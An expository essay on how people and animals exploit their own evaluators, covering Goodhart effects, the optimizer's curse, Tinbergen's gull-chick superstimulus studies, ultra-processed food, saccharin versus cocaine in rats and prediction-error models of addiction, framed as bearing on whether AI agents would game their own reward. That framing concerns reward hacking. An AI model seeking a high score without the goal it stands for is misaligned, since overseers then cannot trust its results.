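# Superstimuli, addiction and self-deception: how people exploit their own evaluators, and what this suggests about AI agents

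## What it means to exploit one's own evaluator

People and other animals rely on signals that stand in for things they cannot check directly. Sweetness, for example, reliably predicted calories in ancestral environments, as the review *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* explains, and individuals who preferred sweet food had an advantage where food was uncertain. A calorie-free sweet drink tastes good because its sweetener activates the same receptors on the tongue as sugar, but it provides almost no energy.

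An *evaluator* is any process in an agent that scores options, experiences or beliefs as better or worse and so steers what the agent does. In the example, the evaluator is taste. The *target* is what the score ought to track, which for taste is nutrition. To *exploit* an evaluator is to get a high score from it in a way that does not deliver the target. The term does not imply blame, since a dieter may want exactly this from the drink. Whether the dieter's approval or the biological function of taste should decide what counts as a malfunction is a separate question.

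Superstimuli (artificial objects that trigger a response more strongly than the natural objects it evolved for), drug addiction and self-deception are larger instances of the same thing. They matter for AI because some writers argue that an agent able to reflect on its own thinking will avoid fooling its own evaluator, and cite people as an example. If people often fool their own evaluators, sometimes knowingly, the example counts against the argument.

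A person has more than one evaluator, and the drink does not satisfy them all. *Neural Mechanisms and Alterations of Sweet Sensing* describes an experiment by Frank and colleagues in which participants could not tell sucrose (table sugar) from the sweetener sucralose when the solutions were equally sweet. Both solutions activated the main taste pathway, but only sucrose activated midbrain regions that use dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. Work on mice points to a further sensor, in the intestine. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports that mice without sweet receptors still come to prefer sugar because it activates a circuit running from gut to brain, and that artificial sweeteners neither activate this circuit nor create such a preference.

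The separation is less clean in people. *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, a randomized trial in healthy young adults, found that only the sugared drink raised glucose and insulin, yet appetite changed by similar amounts across the drinks. The drinks containing stevia also altered activity in reward-related brain regions. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns against assuming that all nonnutritive sweeteners fail to engage the gut–brain pathways. Taste can give a high score while another process in the same body gives a low one, so anyone who claims that people fool "their evaluator" needs to specify which process they mean.

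An animal also could not do without such signals. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call them proxies and give reasons why anything that pursues a goal will depend on them. It often cannot observe the goal itself, and it cannot foresee every circumstance in which the proxy will have to work. To choose consistently between options, it also has to rank them on a single scale, however many things matter. An animal deciding what to eat, for example, has to judge by flavour and smell because the effects of the food will take hours or years to appear.

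### Where the link to the target breaks

The link can fail at the input, when an object looks or tastes better than it is, as with the sweet drink. Receptors, nerves and learning all work normally, but the object has the cue without the thing that used to come with it.

A drug doesn't have to imitate a rewarding object, because it acts directly on the brain's reward signal. *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective* argues that pure drugs bypass the brain's systems for processing information and "give a false signal of a fitness benefit". Drugs also distort what the brain learns. As John and colleagues describe it, a burst of dopamine normally accompanies an unexpected reward and helps the brain assign credit by strengthening the connections behind the action that led to it. A drug that raises dopamine by chemical means strengthens the connections behind drug-taking, whether or not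 the drug benefits the person.

In self-deception, the fault lies in the beliefs that a person feeds into the evaluation. For example, a man might leave letters from his bank unopened and go on feeling solvent. His feeling of security responds correctly to his beliefs about his money, but those beliefs are wrong, and he has helped to keep them wrong. Conviction is also an evaluator, and its target is truth, so such cases often involve two evaluators. The man satisfies his sense of being justified in order to keep satisfying his sense of being safe.

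What can repair the break depends on where it occurs. A sensor in the gut may correct for a misleading taste, but it can't correct for a drug that acts on the signal the brain would use to learn the correction. The man with the letters already has what he needs to correct his belief, and only his reluctance to pick them up stops him.

### The optimizer's curse

Even a fairly accurate evaluator can mislead someone who picks the option with the highest score, because that choice favors options the evaluator has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who take estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are right on average. For example, if three options are all worth exactly zero and their estimates scatter around zero with a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high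 on average.

The effect grows with the number of options. Let

score = true value + error,

where both parts are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, and multiplying by 1.41 gives the average score of the best of ten options: about 2.2. For larger searches Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a formula for the average of the highest of n draws, (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴. For n = 1,000 it comes to 3.24, so the best of a thousand options scores about 4.6.

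Half of each winning score is error. True value and error enter the score in the same way, so the score alone can't be used to separate them. The highest-scoring of ten options scores 2.2 but is worth 1.1, and the highest-scoring of a thousand scores 4.6 but is worth 2.3. A noisier evaluator does worse. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, four-fifths of the winning score is error, and the highest-scoring of a thousand options scores about 7.2 but is worth about 1.45.

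So far the curse is fairly mild. Someone who knew the figures could halve every score in the first example and avoid the disappointment. Halving doesn't change the ranking. The larger search overestimates its top option by more, but it still finds a better option than the smaller search does.

That comfort depends on how the errors are distributed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but far more common than under the bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a true goal that varies evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. In their example the errors are small, and the score and the goal correlate at better than 0.9999 across all options. Yet as selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal among the selected options first rises, then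 drops sharply, and finally returns to its level without selection.

This happens because larger errors tend to overshoot by more. Once a power-law error passes some high mark, its expected excess over that mark is proportional to the mark. A poor option needs a bigger error than a good one to reach the top of the ranking, so among the top scorers, the poor options tend to score higher than the good ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a strict rule of thumb from this. If the correlation between score and goal is 0.9, a chooser facing such errors should select no more narrowly than about the top half. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

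Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general results for errors that are independent of true value. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of the options that pass falls back to the average for all options. If the error's tail is light enough, as with a normal curve, and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without bound. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that led to the paper, explains why. When both true value and error follow a normal curve, extreme values of either are so improbable that a very high score usually combines a fair amount of both. When the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls it "benign" when true value has the heavier tail, because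 a few options are enormously good and a high score tends to pick them out.

Independence is a strong assumption, as readers of the forum post pointed out. One gave the example that a smile on a human-looking face is good evidence of a happy human only until the world contains many more imitation faces than people. In another example from the discussion, the error is large for options of middling value and zero for all others. Strict selection then almost always picks middling options, because only they can reach extreme scores by mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a similar case where the error's tail is thickest for the worst options, and selection drives the goal down without limit.

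Food and drink look more like these dependent cases than like the sum of two bell curves. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, calls the effect of an imperfect correlation "regressional" and contrasts it with an "extremal" failure, in which strong selection picks cases outside the range where the correlation held. Sweetness tracked calories in fruit and honey, but those foods couldn't show whether it would also do so in laboratory sweeteners, which strong selection for sweetness is likely to produce.

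### Who does the searching

The arithmetic takes no interest in who compares the thousand options or why. For judging people's conduct it matters a good deal.

Sometimes the evaluator's error is an accident. Antifreeze contains ethylene glycol, which is sweet and poisonous. *The Human Sweet Tooth* notes that it accounts for a large proportion of deaths by accidental poisoning in dogs, though nobody made it sweet to attract them. A person who views ten flats and takes the one that felt best makes a milder error of the same kind. She wanted a good flat, but the afternoon light or her mood that day also influenced her choice. If someone pointed this out, she would be glad to correct for it.

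In other cases, someone else has done the searching. Suppose a food company tries a thousand recipes on tasters and sells the one that scores highest. In the worked example, that recipe would come with an overestimate of 2.3. A customer who picks up a single packet has compared almost nothing herself, but this doesn't protect her from the overestimate because the company has already done the search.

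The company need not intend to deceive anyone. John and colleagues begin with a case of deliberate gaming in Hanoi in 1902, where the colonial government paid a bounty for rat tails and some residents took to breeding rats. But they insist that a proxy can diverge from its goal without any such intention, so long as something rewards or selects for the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate how this could happen. A designer picks a recommendation algorithm by its estimated power to satisfy a user, and the estimate understates how much past exposure shifts the user's tastes. Estimated and actual satisfaction correlate at 0.8 across 100,000 candidates. The candidate with the highest estimate, 61,099, delivers an actual satisfaction of 986, while the best available would have delivered 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy model as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows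 that a designer who is trying to please a user, and has a fairly good measure of satisfaction, can still serve the user very badly by searching many candidates for the highest estimate.

A person can also search for what fools his own evaluator. He may look for a stronger dose because it is stronger, or for the one friend who can be relied on to say that a lump is nothing. He wants the score, and he knows or half knows that he won't get the target with it. Only this is self-exploitation in the full sense, because the same person seeks out the error and bears the consequences. The dog does not meet this test, but the dieter with the sweet drink does, in a minor and benign way.

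The boundary between accident and deliberate self-deception is not sharp. Learning from reward is a kind of search, so a child who tries many snacks and goes back to whichever felt best will drift towards those that taste good without being nourishing, even though he never intends to fool his sense of taste. John and colleagues make the same point about addiction, where the things competing inside the brain are representations of actions and stimuli, which cannot form intentions. Much of the difficulty in the human cases comes from behaviour like this, which is neither purely accidental nor deliberate.

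The effect of intelligence also depends on who is searching. A thoughtful person can correct for her own errors and learn to distrust a product that seems too good. But once she wants the high score for its own sake, the same thoughtfulness makes her better at getting it and at justifying the pursuit. It therefore matters in each case who was searching and for what, and this may change over time. A smoker may have taken the first cigarette by chance, from a brand that a company had spent years refining, but later deliberately seek out more, even going out in the rain to buy them.

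## Superstimuli: gull chicks and ultra-processed food

A newly hatched gull cannot feed itself, so it pecks at its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. Adult herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red spot on the lower half, and chicks aim most of their pecks at the spot without being taught to. Some process in the chick scores how worthwhile it is to peck at each object in front of it, and that score should track whether a parent with food is there.

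The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made this response famous. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate behaviour responds to a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and ignores the rest. A male stickleback guarding its territory attacked crude models with red bellies much more fiercely than lifelike models without them. The ornithologist David Lack found that robins would attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Responding to so few features works well for a robin as long as the only red-breasted things nearby are other robins, but an object with only those features can trigger the full response.

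Tinbergen cited a 1937 test in which a biologist named Goethe showed chicks two stuffed herring gull heads, one with its red spot painted yellow. Two chicks from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red spot and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen thought this proved that the spot mattered, but he wanted someone to try other colours and to move the patch to the base of the bill.

He ran such an experiment himself, using cardboard heads with patches of different colours in different places on their yellow beaks. In the figures he first published, in a Dutch journal in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later put this down to his mistake of showing the red-patched head more often than any of the others, and he adjusted his data to allow for it.

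According to Machteld, a biologist who did a doctorate under Carel ten Cate at Leiden, Tinbergen left his data sheets and cardboard models behind when he moved to Oxford, and they reached ten Cate many years later. In a 2009 essay, ten Cate compared the sheets with Tinbergen's published accounts. He found that over the years the accounts drifted further from the data on when and how Tinbergen had done the experiment, as well as on its outcome. A news report of the time, quoted in Talpa's *The red spot*, likened the study to an anecdote that grows more legendary with each telling. Ten Cate's essay discusses whether expectancy bias, researchers' tendency to find what they expect, helps explain the changes.

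In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues ran the experiment twice with replicas of the cardboard heads. The first time, they followed Tinbergen's actual procedure and showed the red-patched head more often than the rest. Red again failed to come first, and the chicks lost interest in that head faster than in the others. The second time, they showed every head equally often, which Tinbergen had never done. Red came first, as he had guessed it would, and the order of the remaining heads stayed the same.

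So the basic claim still holds, though for many years the evidence for it was weaker than readers knew. The replication also shows that how often a chick pecks depends on what it has already seen as well as on the object in front of it.

### A red rod with three white bands

If a chick responds to a few features of the bill, exaggerating those features might draw a stronger response than the bill does. In 1950, Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that this happens. Herring gull chicks pecked more at a long, thin, red rod with three white bands near its tip than at any other object the researchers tried, although the rod looks very little like a gull.

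Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically. Ross-Smith (2009) did so in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, using a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so none had ever seen a gull, and tested them at an average age of 23 hours. Each chick saw three objects for 30 seconds at a time. On average, the chicks pecked the 3 mm thick rod 21.7 times, a flat card model of an adult's head in profile 17.1 times, and a card model of the head from below 16.2 times.

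She included the view from below to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation. They supposed that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, so that the red spot looks long and thin, and that the rod exaggerates this view. If they were right, the model from below should have done better than the profile, but it did not. Their explanation also does not account for the white bands, or for species such as the black-headed gull, whose chicks prefer such rods too although the adults have no red spot. And it concerns only the first feed, whereas the rod's advantage in Ross-Smith's experiment grew as the chicks got older.

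Ross-Smith ran two further experiments, each with 22 incubator-hatched chicks, to test the effects of the rod's four features. In one, she gave an ordinary card head just one of these features. In the other, she gave it three. The table shows the average number of pecks in 30 seconds.

| Feature of the rod | Head with this feature only | Head with the other three features |
|---|---|---|
| White bands | 17.1 | 14.1 |
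| Red colour | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *Ordinary head, for comparison* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *Complete rod, for comparison* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

The white bands increase pecking the most, and red comes second. In the first experiment, the effects of the features roughly add up. Individually, the four features raise the count above that of the ordinary head by 6.7, 3.5, 0.6 and 0.1 pecks, a total of 10.9, and the complete rod raises it by 10.5. A chick that scores objects this way responds to each feature without checking whether the features belong together or to a bird.

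In the second column, the ordinary head drew about twice as many pecks as in the first, though it was the same head in both experiments. Most of the other objects in the second experiment had several of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suggests that these objects raised the chicks' general readiness to peck. The rod's lead over the ordinary head shrank to about two pecks, a difference well within chance. How far a superstimulus outdoes the natural object therefore varies with what else the animal has recently encountered, although textbook accounts tend to treat a superstimulus as a kind of object.

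Exaggerating a feature further does not always make it more attractive. Ross-Smith varied the rod's thickness from 1 to 12 mm in tests on 54 chicks taken from nests. The chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick and less at thinner or thicker ones.

Ross-Smith finds another explanation more plausible, that the rod resembles food. Gull parents often bring small, soft prey to young chicks, and reddish, segmented ragworms were common in the food of the youngest chicks on Flat Holm. When she offered chicks a choice of plain or striped food, they consistently chose the striped. Conover and Miller had earlier noticed that chicks peep when they peck at model heads but keep fairly quiet when they peck at rods, as if they were trying to eat the rod rather than beg from it. However, chicks showed no general preference for a rod banded along its whole length over one with three bands, though a worm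 has many segments. She answers that regurgitated worms arrive in a tangle that shows only a few segments at once. She does not regard the feeding explanation as proven, and her experiments could not exclude neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran's proposal that the preference is an accident of the chick's wiring.

What kind of mistake the chick is making depends on which explanation is right. If it takes the rod for a parent's bill, the rod exaggerates the real thing, but if it takes the rod for a worm, the rod may just be a passable fake. Under Ramachandran's proposal, the preference didn't evolve to pick out any particular object, and the rod happens to excite a nervous system that evolution shaped for other objects.

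Experience quickly changed how chicks responded to heads. Among chicks from nests, the heavier ones, which were probably older and had seen more of their parents, pecked more at real heads and less at flat card ones than the lighter chicks did. Even within a single session, chicks pecked less at the third object shown than at the first. But heavier chicks did not peck less at the rod, and incubator-hatched chicks pecked at it more as they aged over the first two days. So experience sharpened the chicks' sense of what a parent looks like without correcting their misfiring response to the rod. However, none of these chicks had long to learn that rods give no food, and the experiments don't show whether a month of unrewarded pecking would have weakened the response.

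Ross-Smith suggests that gulls have not evolved the white bands that chicks peck at so readily because too stimulating a bill would be a handicap. Sustained pecking uses energy, and the chick has to turn from the bill to the food once the food appears. Parent and chick both benefit when the chick is fed, which limits how exaggerated the signal can become. Cuckoos share no such interest with their hosts. A cuckoo chick has a large, colourful gape and an intense begging call, and some biologists think that these stimulate the host parents more than their own young do. If so, natural selection among cuckoos has produced a superstimulus, much as the food company did by searching through a thousand recipes.

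### Peak shift

Learning can produce a similar effect. Ross-Smith describes *peak shift*, which experimental psychologists have studied in animals trained to tell two stimuli apart. If an animal is rewarded for responding to one value on a scale but not to a neighbouring value, it often responds most strongly to a third value, past the rewarded one and further from the unrewarded one.

Suppose that an animal finds fruit of sweetness 50 ripe and good, and fruit of sweetness 40 unripe and disappointing. Each lesson spreads to similar fruit. Let the attraction to a fruit of sweetness *x* follow a normal curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and let the inhibition follow a curve of the same width centred on 40 but only 0.6 as high. The animal's response is the difference between the two:

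response = exp(−(x − 50)²/200) − 0.6 × exp(−(x − 40)²/200).

At a sweetness of 50, attraction peaks at 1 and inhibition is 0.36, which leaves a net response of 0.64. At 53.5, attraction drops only to 0.94 while inhibition drops to 0.24, which leaves 0.70, close to the maximum net response. The animal therefore responds most strongly to a sweetness near 53.5, even though it has never been rewarded for choosing it.

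This happens because a normal curve is almost flat at its top, so a small step up from 50 barely reduces attraction. The inhibition curve is steepest one standard deviation from its centre, which is where 50 lies, so the same step reduces inhibition sharply. Stronger inhibition moves the peak further. If the inhibition curve is 0.9 times as high as the attraction curve, the response peaks at about 55. Beyond its peak the response falls, and with the original figures it is down to 0.53 at a sweetness of 60.

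When sweeter fruit is riper, the learner makes a sensible guess about fruit it hasn't tried by leaning away from the bad value. The guess goes wrong when someone can make food sweet without ripeness. A confectioner who tries many recipes on such customers will settle near 53.5 without knowing anything about normal curves. If the new sweet then becomes the rewarded value and ordinary fruit the disappointing one, the peak moves again.

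Peak shift cannot explain the preference of Ross-Smith's incubator-hatched chicks, because nobody had trained them. It also doesn't easily explain the appeal of the white bands, because it exaggerates an existing feature and gulls have no white bands on their bills. Some researchers nevertheless consider the innate and learned effects essentially the same phenomenon, and Ross-Smith places them on a continuum according to how much each depends on experience. People learn many of their food preferences, so the learned end is probably more relevant to them.

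### Ultra-processed food

In a 2010 book, the psychologist Deirdre Barrett extended Tinbergen's idea to people. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and protecting territory evolved for life on the savannah and have not had time to adapt to a densely populated, technological world. On this view, a modern snack affects a person in roughly the way the red rod affects a gull chick.

An argument from evolution cannot show that a particular kind of food makes people eat more. *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) tested this directly. Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations made mostly of cheap ingredients and additives, with little whole food. Other writers had suggested that manufacturers engineer these foods to have supernormal appeal, and studies had linked them to obesity and other poor health, but no randomised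 trial had shown that they cause overeating.

Hall and colleagues had ten men and ten women, aged 31 on average, live in a hospital research ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on a diet with more than 80% of its calories from ultra-processed food and two weeks on a diet with none, in random order, so the researchers could compare each person's results on the two diets. The two diets' meals, as offered, were matched for total calories, sugar, salt and fibre, and closely matched for fat and carbohydrate. Including snacks, the researchers provided about twice as much food as each person needed, and told everyone to eat as much or as little as they liked.

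People ate 508 kcal more per day on the ultra-processed diet than on the unprocessed one. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg in two weeks on the other. Nearly all the extra energy came from meals, with no reliable difference in snacking. The order of the diets made no detectable difference. In the final week of each diet, when any carry-over from the previous one should have faded, the gap was still 459 kcal a day.

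These effects are large, and they are hard to dismiss because what people ate was controlled on the ward. But the trial had twenty participants and lasted one month. Intake on the ultra-processed diet also fell by about 25 kcal each day, while intake on the unprocessed diet showed no reliable trend, so a longer trial might have found a smaller gap.

Each participant also spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured energy use, eating from a fixed menu not served on other days. On those days people ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 kcal on the ultra-processed one and 2,627 kcal on the other. Being in the chamber may have changed how they ate. Or the chamber menus may have lacked whatever drives the effect, in which case processing itself is not the cause.

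### Which feature does the work

The participants' ratings give little support to the explanation that the gull comparison suggests, that people eat more of the ultra-processed food because it tastes better. On a 100-point scale, their pleasantness ratings for the two diets differed by about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. They also found the diets about equally familiar.

These ratings don't fully rule out pleasure as the explanation. With only twenty people, the trial could have missed a modest difference in enjoyment, and a rating of a whole meal may miss changes during it. People can also want a food more than they enjoy it (the "wanting" of addiction research). Tinbergen measured his chicks' responses by counting pecks, and the nearest equivalent in the trial is the amount eaten, which did go up. Still, the ratings count against the view that ultra-processed food works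 by giving exceptional pleasure.

Energy density, or calories per gram, is a stronger candidate. The two sets of meals matched only because Hall and colleagues dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks served with the ultra-processed meals. Drinks do little to satisfy hunger, and without them the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more calories per gram than the unprocessed ones (1.96 kcal against 1.06).

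What people ate supports the same conclusion. The food and drink they chose on the ultra-processed diet had about 25% more calories per gram than on the other diet, and they consumed roughly a fifth more calories in total. These figures imply that the total weight of what they consumed hardly differed between the diets. We would expect this if people stopped eating at a roughly fixed weight or volume, even if they found both diets equally delicious.

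People also ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 7 grams a minute. Hall and colleagues suggest that the food was softer and easier to chew and swallow, so people had eaten more by the time they began to feel full. In earlier studies, a 20% change in eating speed altered intake by 10 to 13%. In the trial, the people whose eating speed rose most between the diets also tended to increase their intake most, with a correlation of 0.45. But that correlation used calories per minute, which rises with energy density as well as speed, so it cannot separate the two.

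The last possible explanation is the balance of nutrients. On the ultra-processed diet, people ate 280 kcal more carbohydrate and 230 kcal more fat a day, but their protein intake differed by only 2 kcal. Some nutrition researchers hold that people eat until they have had a certain amount of protein, an idea called *protein leverage*. Protein supplied 14% of the calories in the ultra-processed food on offer and 15.6% in the food on the other diet. Someone who aims for a fixed amount of protein therefore has to eat about 11% more calories on the ultra-processed diet (15.6/14 ≈ 1.11). Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the extra calories.

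They also raise the difficulty that people who wanted protein could have picked the items richest in it and left the rest. Hall and colleagues suggest that this may be hard with ultra-processed food because so many of the products are composites. To get the protein in a breaded chicken nugget, a person also has to eat its starch and fat.

The participants ate almost the same amount of protein on two very different menus, even though they were served twice as much food as they needed. This may have been partly coincidence. But if some process in the body was regulating protein intake, then at least one human evaluator was tracking a nutrient rather well while total energy intake was poorly controlled. That process would also have contributed to the overeating, since people could get the protein only by eating everything that came with it.

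Energy density, eating speed and protein can all affect intake at once, and a trial that varied them together cannot show how much each contributes. Hall and colleagues proposed matching the diets more closely for protein and for the energy density of the solid food, and including ultra-processed foods that people eat slowly. For now, the evidence favours a different mechanism from the gull chick's. The red rod excites the process that starts a chick pecking, whereas dense, soft food may work mainly by delivering many calories before the processes that stop a person eating can respond. However, participants reported similar fullness on the two diets after Hall and colleagues adjusted the scores for energy intake. If the ultra-processed food had filled people less per calorie, those scores should have been lower on that diet. It is unclear whether the questionnaire was too blunt to detect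 a signal that arrives a few minutes late.

### Saccharin and cocaine

The food in Hall's trial did provide energy, but too much of it. Saccharin is a clearer case of a signal without its target, because it tastes sweet but has no calories. In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between two levers. One delivered an intravenous dose of cocaine, and the other gave 20 seconds of access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day the rats tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart.

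Forty-three rats with no experience of either reward faced this choice. They showed no preference on the first day, but by the second they reliably favoured saccharin. Across the experiments, 94% of the animals preferred saccharin. They still chose cocaine about 15% of the time, and they preferred it to plain water, so thirst does not explain the result.

Lenoir and colleagues then tried to shift the preference towards cocaine. They raised the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions. They delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, because cocaine takes about 6 seconds to act. They also quadrupled the number of lever presses required for either reward. The delay slightly weakened the preference for saccharin and the extra presses strengthened it, but none of the three changes reversed it.

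Previous experience with the drug made little difference. Eleven rats first had access to cocaine for six hours a day over three weeks, and their daily intake rose from about 7 to 26 mg, an escalation that researchers regard as a hallmark of addiction. Given the choice, they too came to prefer saccharin, and after ten days none favoured cocaine. Another ten rats could take cocaine freely for an hour before each day's choices, and they also turned to saccharin. This last result is weaker evidence, because those rats may already have had enough cocaine by the time they chose.

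The rats also preferred ordinary sugar to cocaine when Lenoir and colleagues used a solution as sweet as the saccharin. Sweetness was therefore enough to make them prefer a solution to cocaine, with or without calories. Calories may still have mattered, because the rats chose the sweet lever so often in both cases that the test was unlikely to reveal a modest advantage for real sugar. Rats may have a sugar sensor in the gut that doesn't respond to saccharin, as mice do, but they still chose saccharin day after day.

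Lenoir and colleagues offer an explanation close to Barrett's, which they present as speculation. Sweet receptors evolved in environments poor in sugar, and modern concentrations overstimulate them, which may produce a reward signal strong enough to override self-control. Their data support the first half of this explanation better than the second. A rat in a bare cage gave up nothing by choosing a short, harmless drink, so its choices cannot show that it would have kept drinking to its own detriment. Nor does preferring one reward to another in a two-way choice show that the preferred reward is more addictive. The experiment does show that a taste can determine an animal's choices, even against a strong competing reward, when the benefit that the taste evolved to indicate is entirely absent.

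### How far the gull model carries over

In all three cases, somebody has altered the cues that an animal relies on. The cases otherwise differ in ways that affect what we can infer about people.

Unlike the gull chick and the rat, which respond to something that gives them nothing, the people in Hall's trial ate real food that met a real need, but they ate more than they needed. For most of human history, a cue that led people to eat extra when food was plentiful would often have helped them, because a lean season might follow. Taste and hunger evolved to lead people to plenty of energy, and they did so on the ultra-processed diet. If something failed, it was the process that compares what a person has eaten with what she needs. One can still call this the exploitation of an evaluator, but only if the evaluator's target is the right amount of food rather than food in general.

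The gull and human experiments also provide different kinds of evidence. Ross-Smith could add white bands to a card head and count the extra pecks. In Hall's trial, several features of the meals changed together, so we can only infer which of them act on people as the white bands act on chicks. The rod drew about 27% more pecks than the ordinary head, and people ate about a fifth more on the ultra-processed diet, but these figures are unrelated and tell us little here.

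Neither the chicks nor the people in the trial had sought out a stronger stimulus. The chicks pecked at what an experimenter held up, and the people on the ward ate the diet they were randomly assigned. The trial shows that people eat more when they live on ultra-processed food, but it doesn't show whether they would choose it over the alternative for its effect on them.

Outside the ward, people choose ultra-processed food for themselves, and not always because of its taste. Hall and colleagues estimated that the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day of ultra-processed meals cost $106 a week, compared with $151 for unprocessed meals. Ultra-processed food also keeps for longer and takes less time to prepare. Someone who buys it to save money and time, and then eats more than she meant to, has been affected by a flaw in her sense of fullness without intending it. She would be exploiting the flaw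 if she chose a brand of crisps because she knew it never filled her and she wanted to keep eating through a long film.

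## Drug addiction: how a drug changes what is learned and wanted

An addictive drug acts directly on the brain's chemistry, unlike a packet of crisps. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, the neuroscientist A. David Redish (2021) points out that every drug that people or animals reliably take voluntarily resembles a chemical that nerve cells already use. Heroin activates the receptors for the brain's own opioids, nicotine activates receptors for the chemical messenger acetylcholine, and cocaine blocks the process that clears dopamine after a nerve cell releases it.

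Researchers broadly agree on this pharmacology but disagree about how it leads to addiction. In Redish's model, the main change is in the value that the brain learns to attach to drug-taking. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge argue that the main change is in how strongly the drug and its cues attract the user. Both of these influential theories differ from the obvious explanation, which is that users keep taking drugs because drugs feel good.

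### The reward prediction error

Redish illustrates learning from reward with a soda machine. Someone who pays for one can and gets two becomes more willing to use the machine again, and someone who gets nothing becomes less willing. Someone who gets one can, as expected, still enjoys the drink but learns nothing new, so their willingness to use the machine stays the same.

Learning here depends on the *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward someone receives or newly expects and the reward he expected before. In a standard model called temporal-difference learning, the error is

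δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward that arrives on moving from one situation to the next, and V is the learned value of a situation, meaning the total reward the learner expects from that point on. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to rewards that are further off. After each step, the learner adds a fraction η of the error, the learning rate, to the old value:

new V(now) = old V(now) + ηδ.

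Suppose a monkey hears a tone, then gets juice worth 1, and the trial ends. At first the tone has no value, so the juice produces an error of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the tone rises to 0.1. The next error is 0.9, and the value rises to 0.19. Each trial removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the value reaches 0.65 after ten trials and 0.99 after 44. It never passes 1, because at 1 the expected reward cancels the actual one, the error is zero and learning stops.

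By then the tone itself produces an error, because the monkey cannot predict when it will sound. V(next) jumps from 0 to almost 1 while r is still 0. Recordings from macaques in the 1990s closely fitted this pattern. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward. They did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward did not arrive.

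### A signal that expectation cannot cancel

In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what would happen if a drug's burst of dopamine counted as a prediction error however well the user knew what was coming. Redish wrote D for the size of the burst and changed the error to

δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(now) + D, D).

The error is now the larger of two quantities, so it cannot fall below D. If D is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, each use raises the learned value by at least 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and 500 uses raise it by at least 10. The table shows the learned value for juice worth 1 and for a drug that gives the same ordinary reward plus D. The second row adds D but lets the error fall below D.

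| Number of experiences | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural reward | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drug, with D added but no floor | 0.78 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Drug, in Redish's model | 0.78 | 1.66 | 2.66 | 10.66 |

The value grows without limit only under the assumption that the error never falls below D, however high the learner's expectation. If D were added without this floor, the learner would come to expect a reward of 1.2 and the error would disappear as usual.

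Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value grows without bound, because the body compensates for repeated doses. He tried a version of the model in which dopamine loses 1% of its effect with each dose. With the figures above, the guaranteed increases would add up to only about 2, no matter how long the person used the drug. The simulated user otherwise behaved much as before.

A large enough alternative reward still drew the simulated user away from the drug, though less easily as experience with the drug grew. This agrees with studies in which people choosing between cocaine and money took less cocaine when offered more money. Raising the cost of the drug also reduced simulated drug-taking, but only about half as steeply as higher costs reduced the pursuit of natural rewards.

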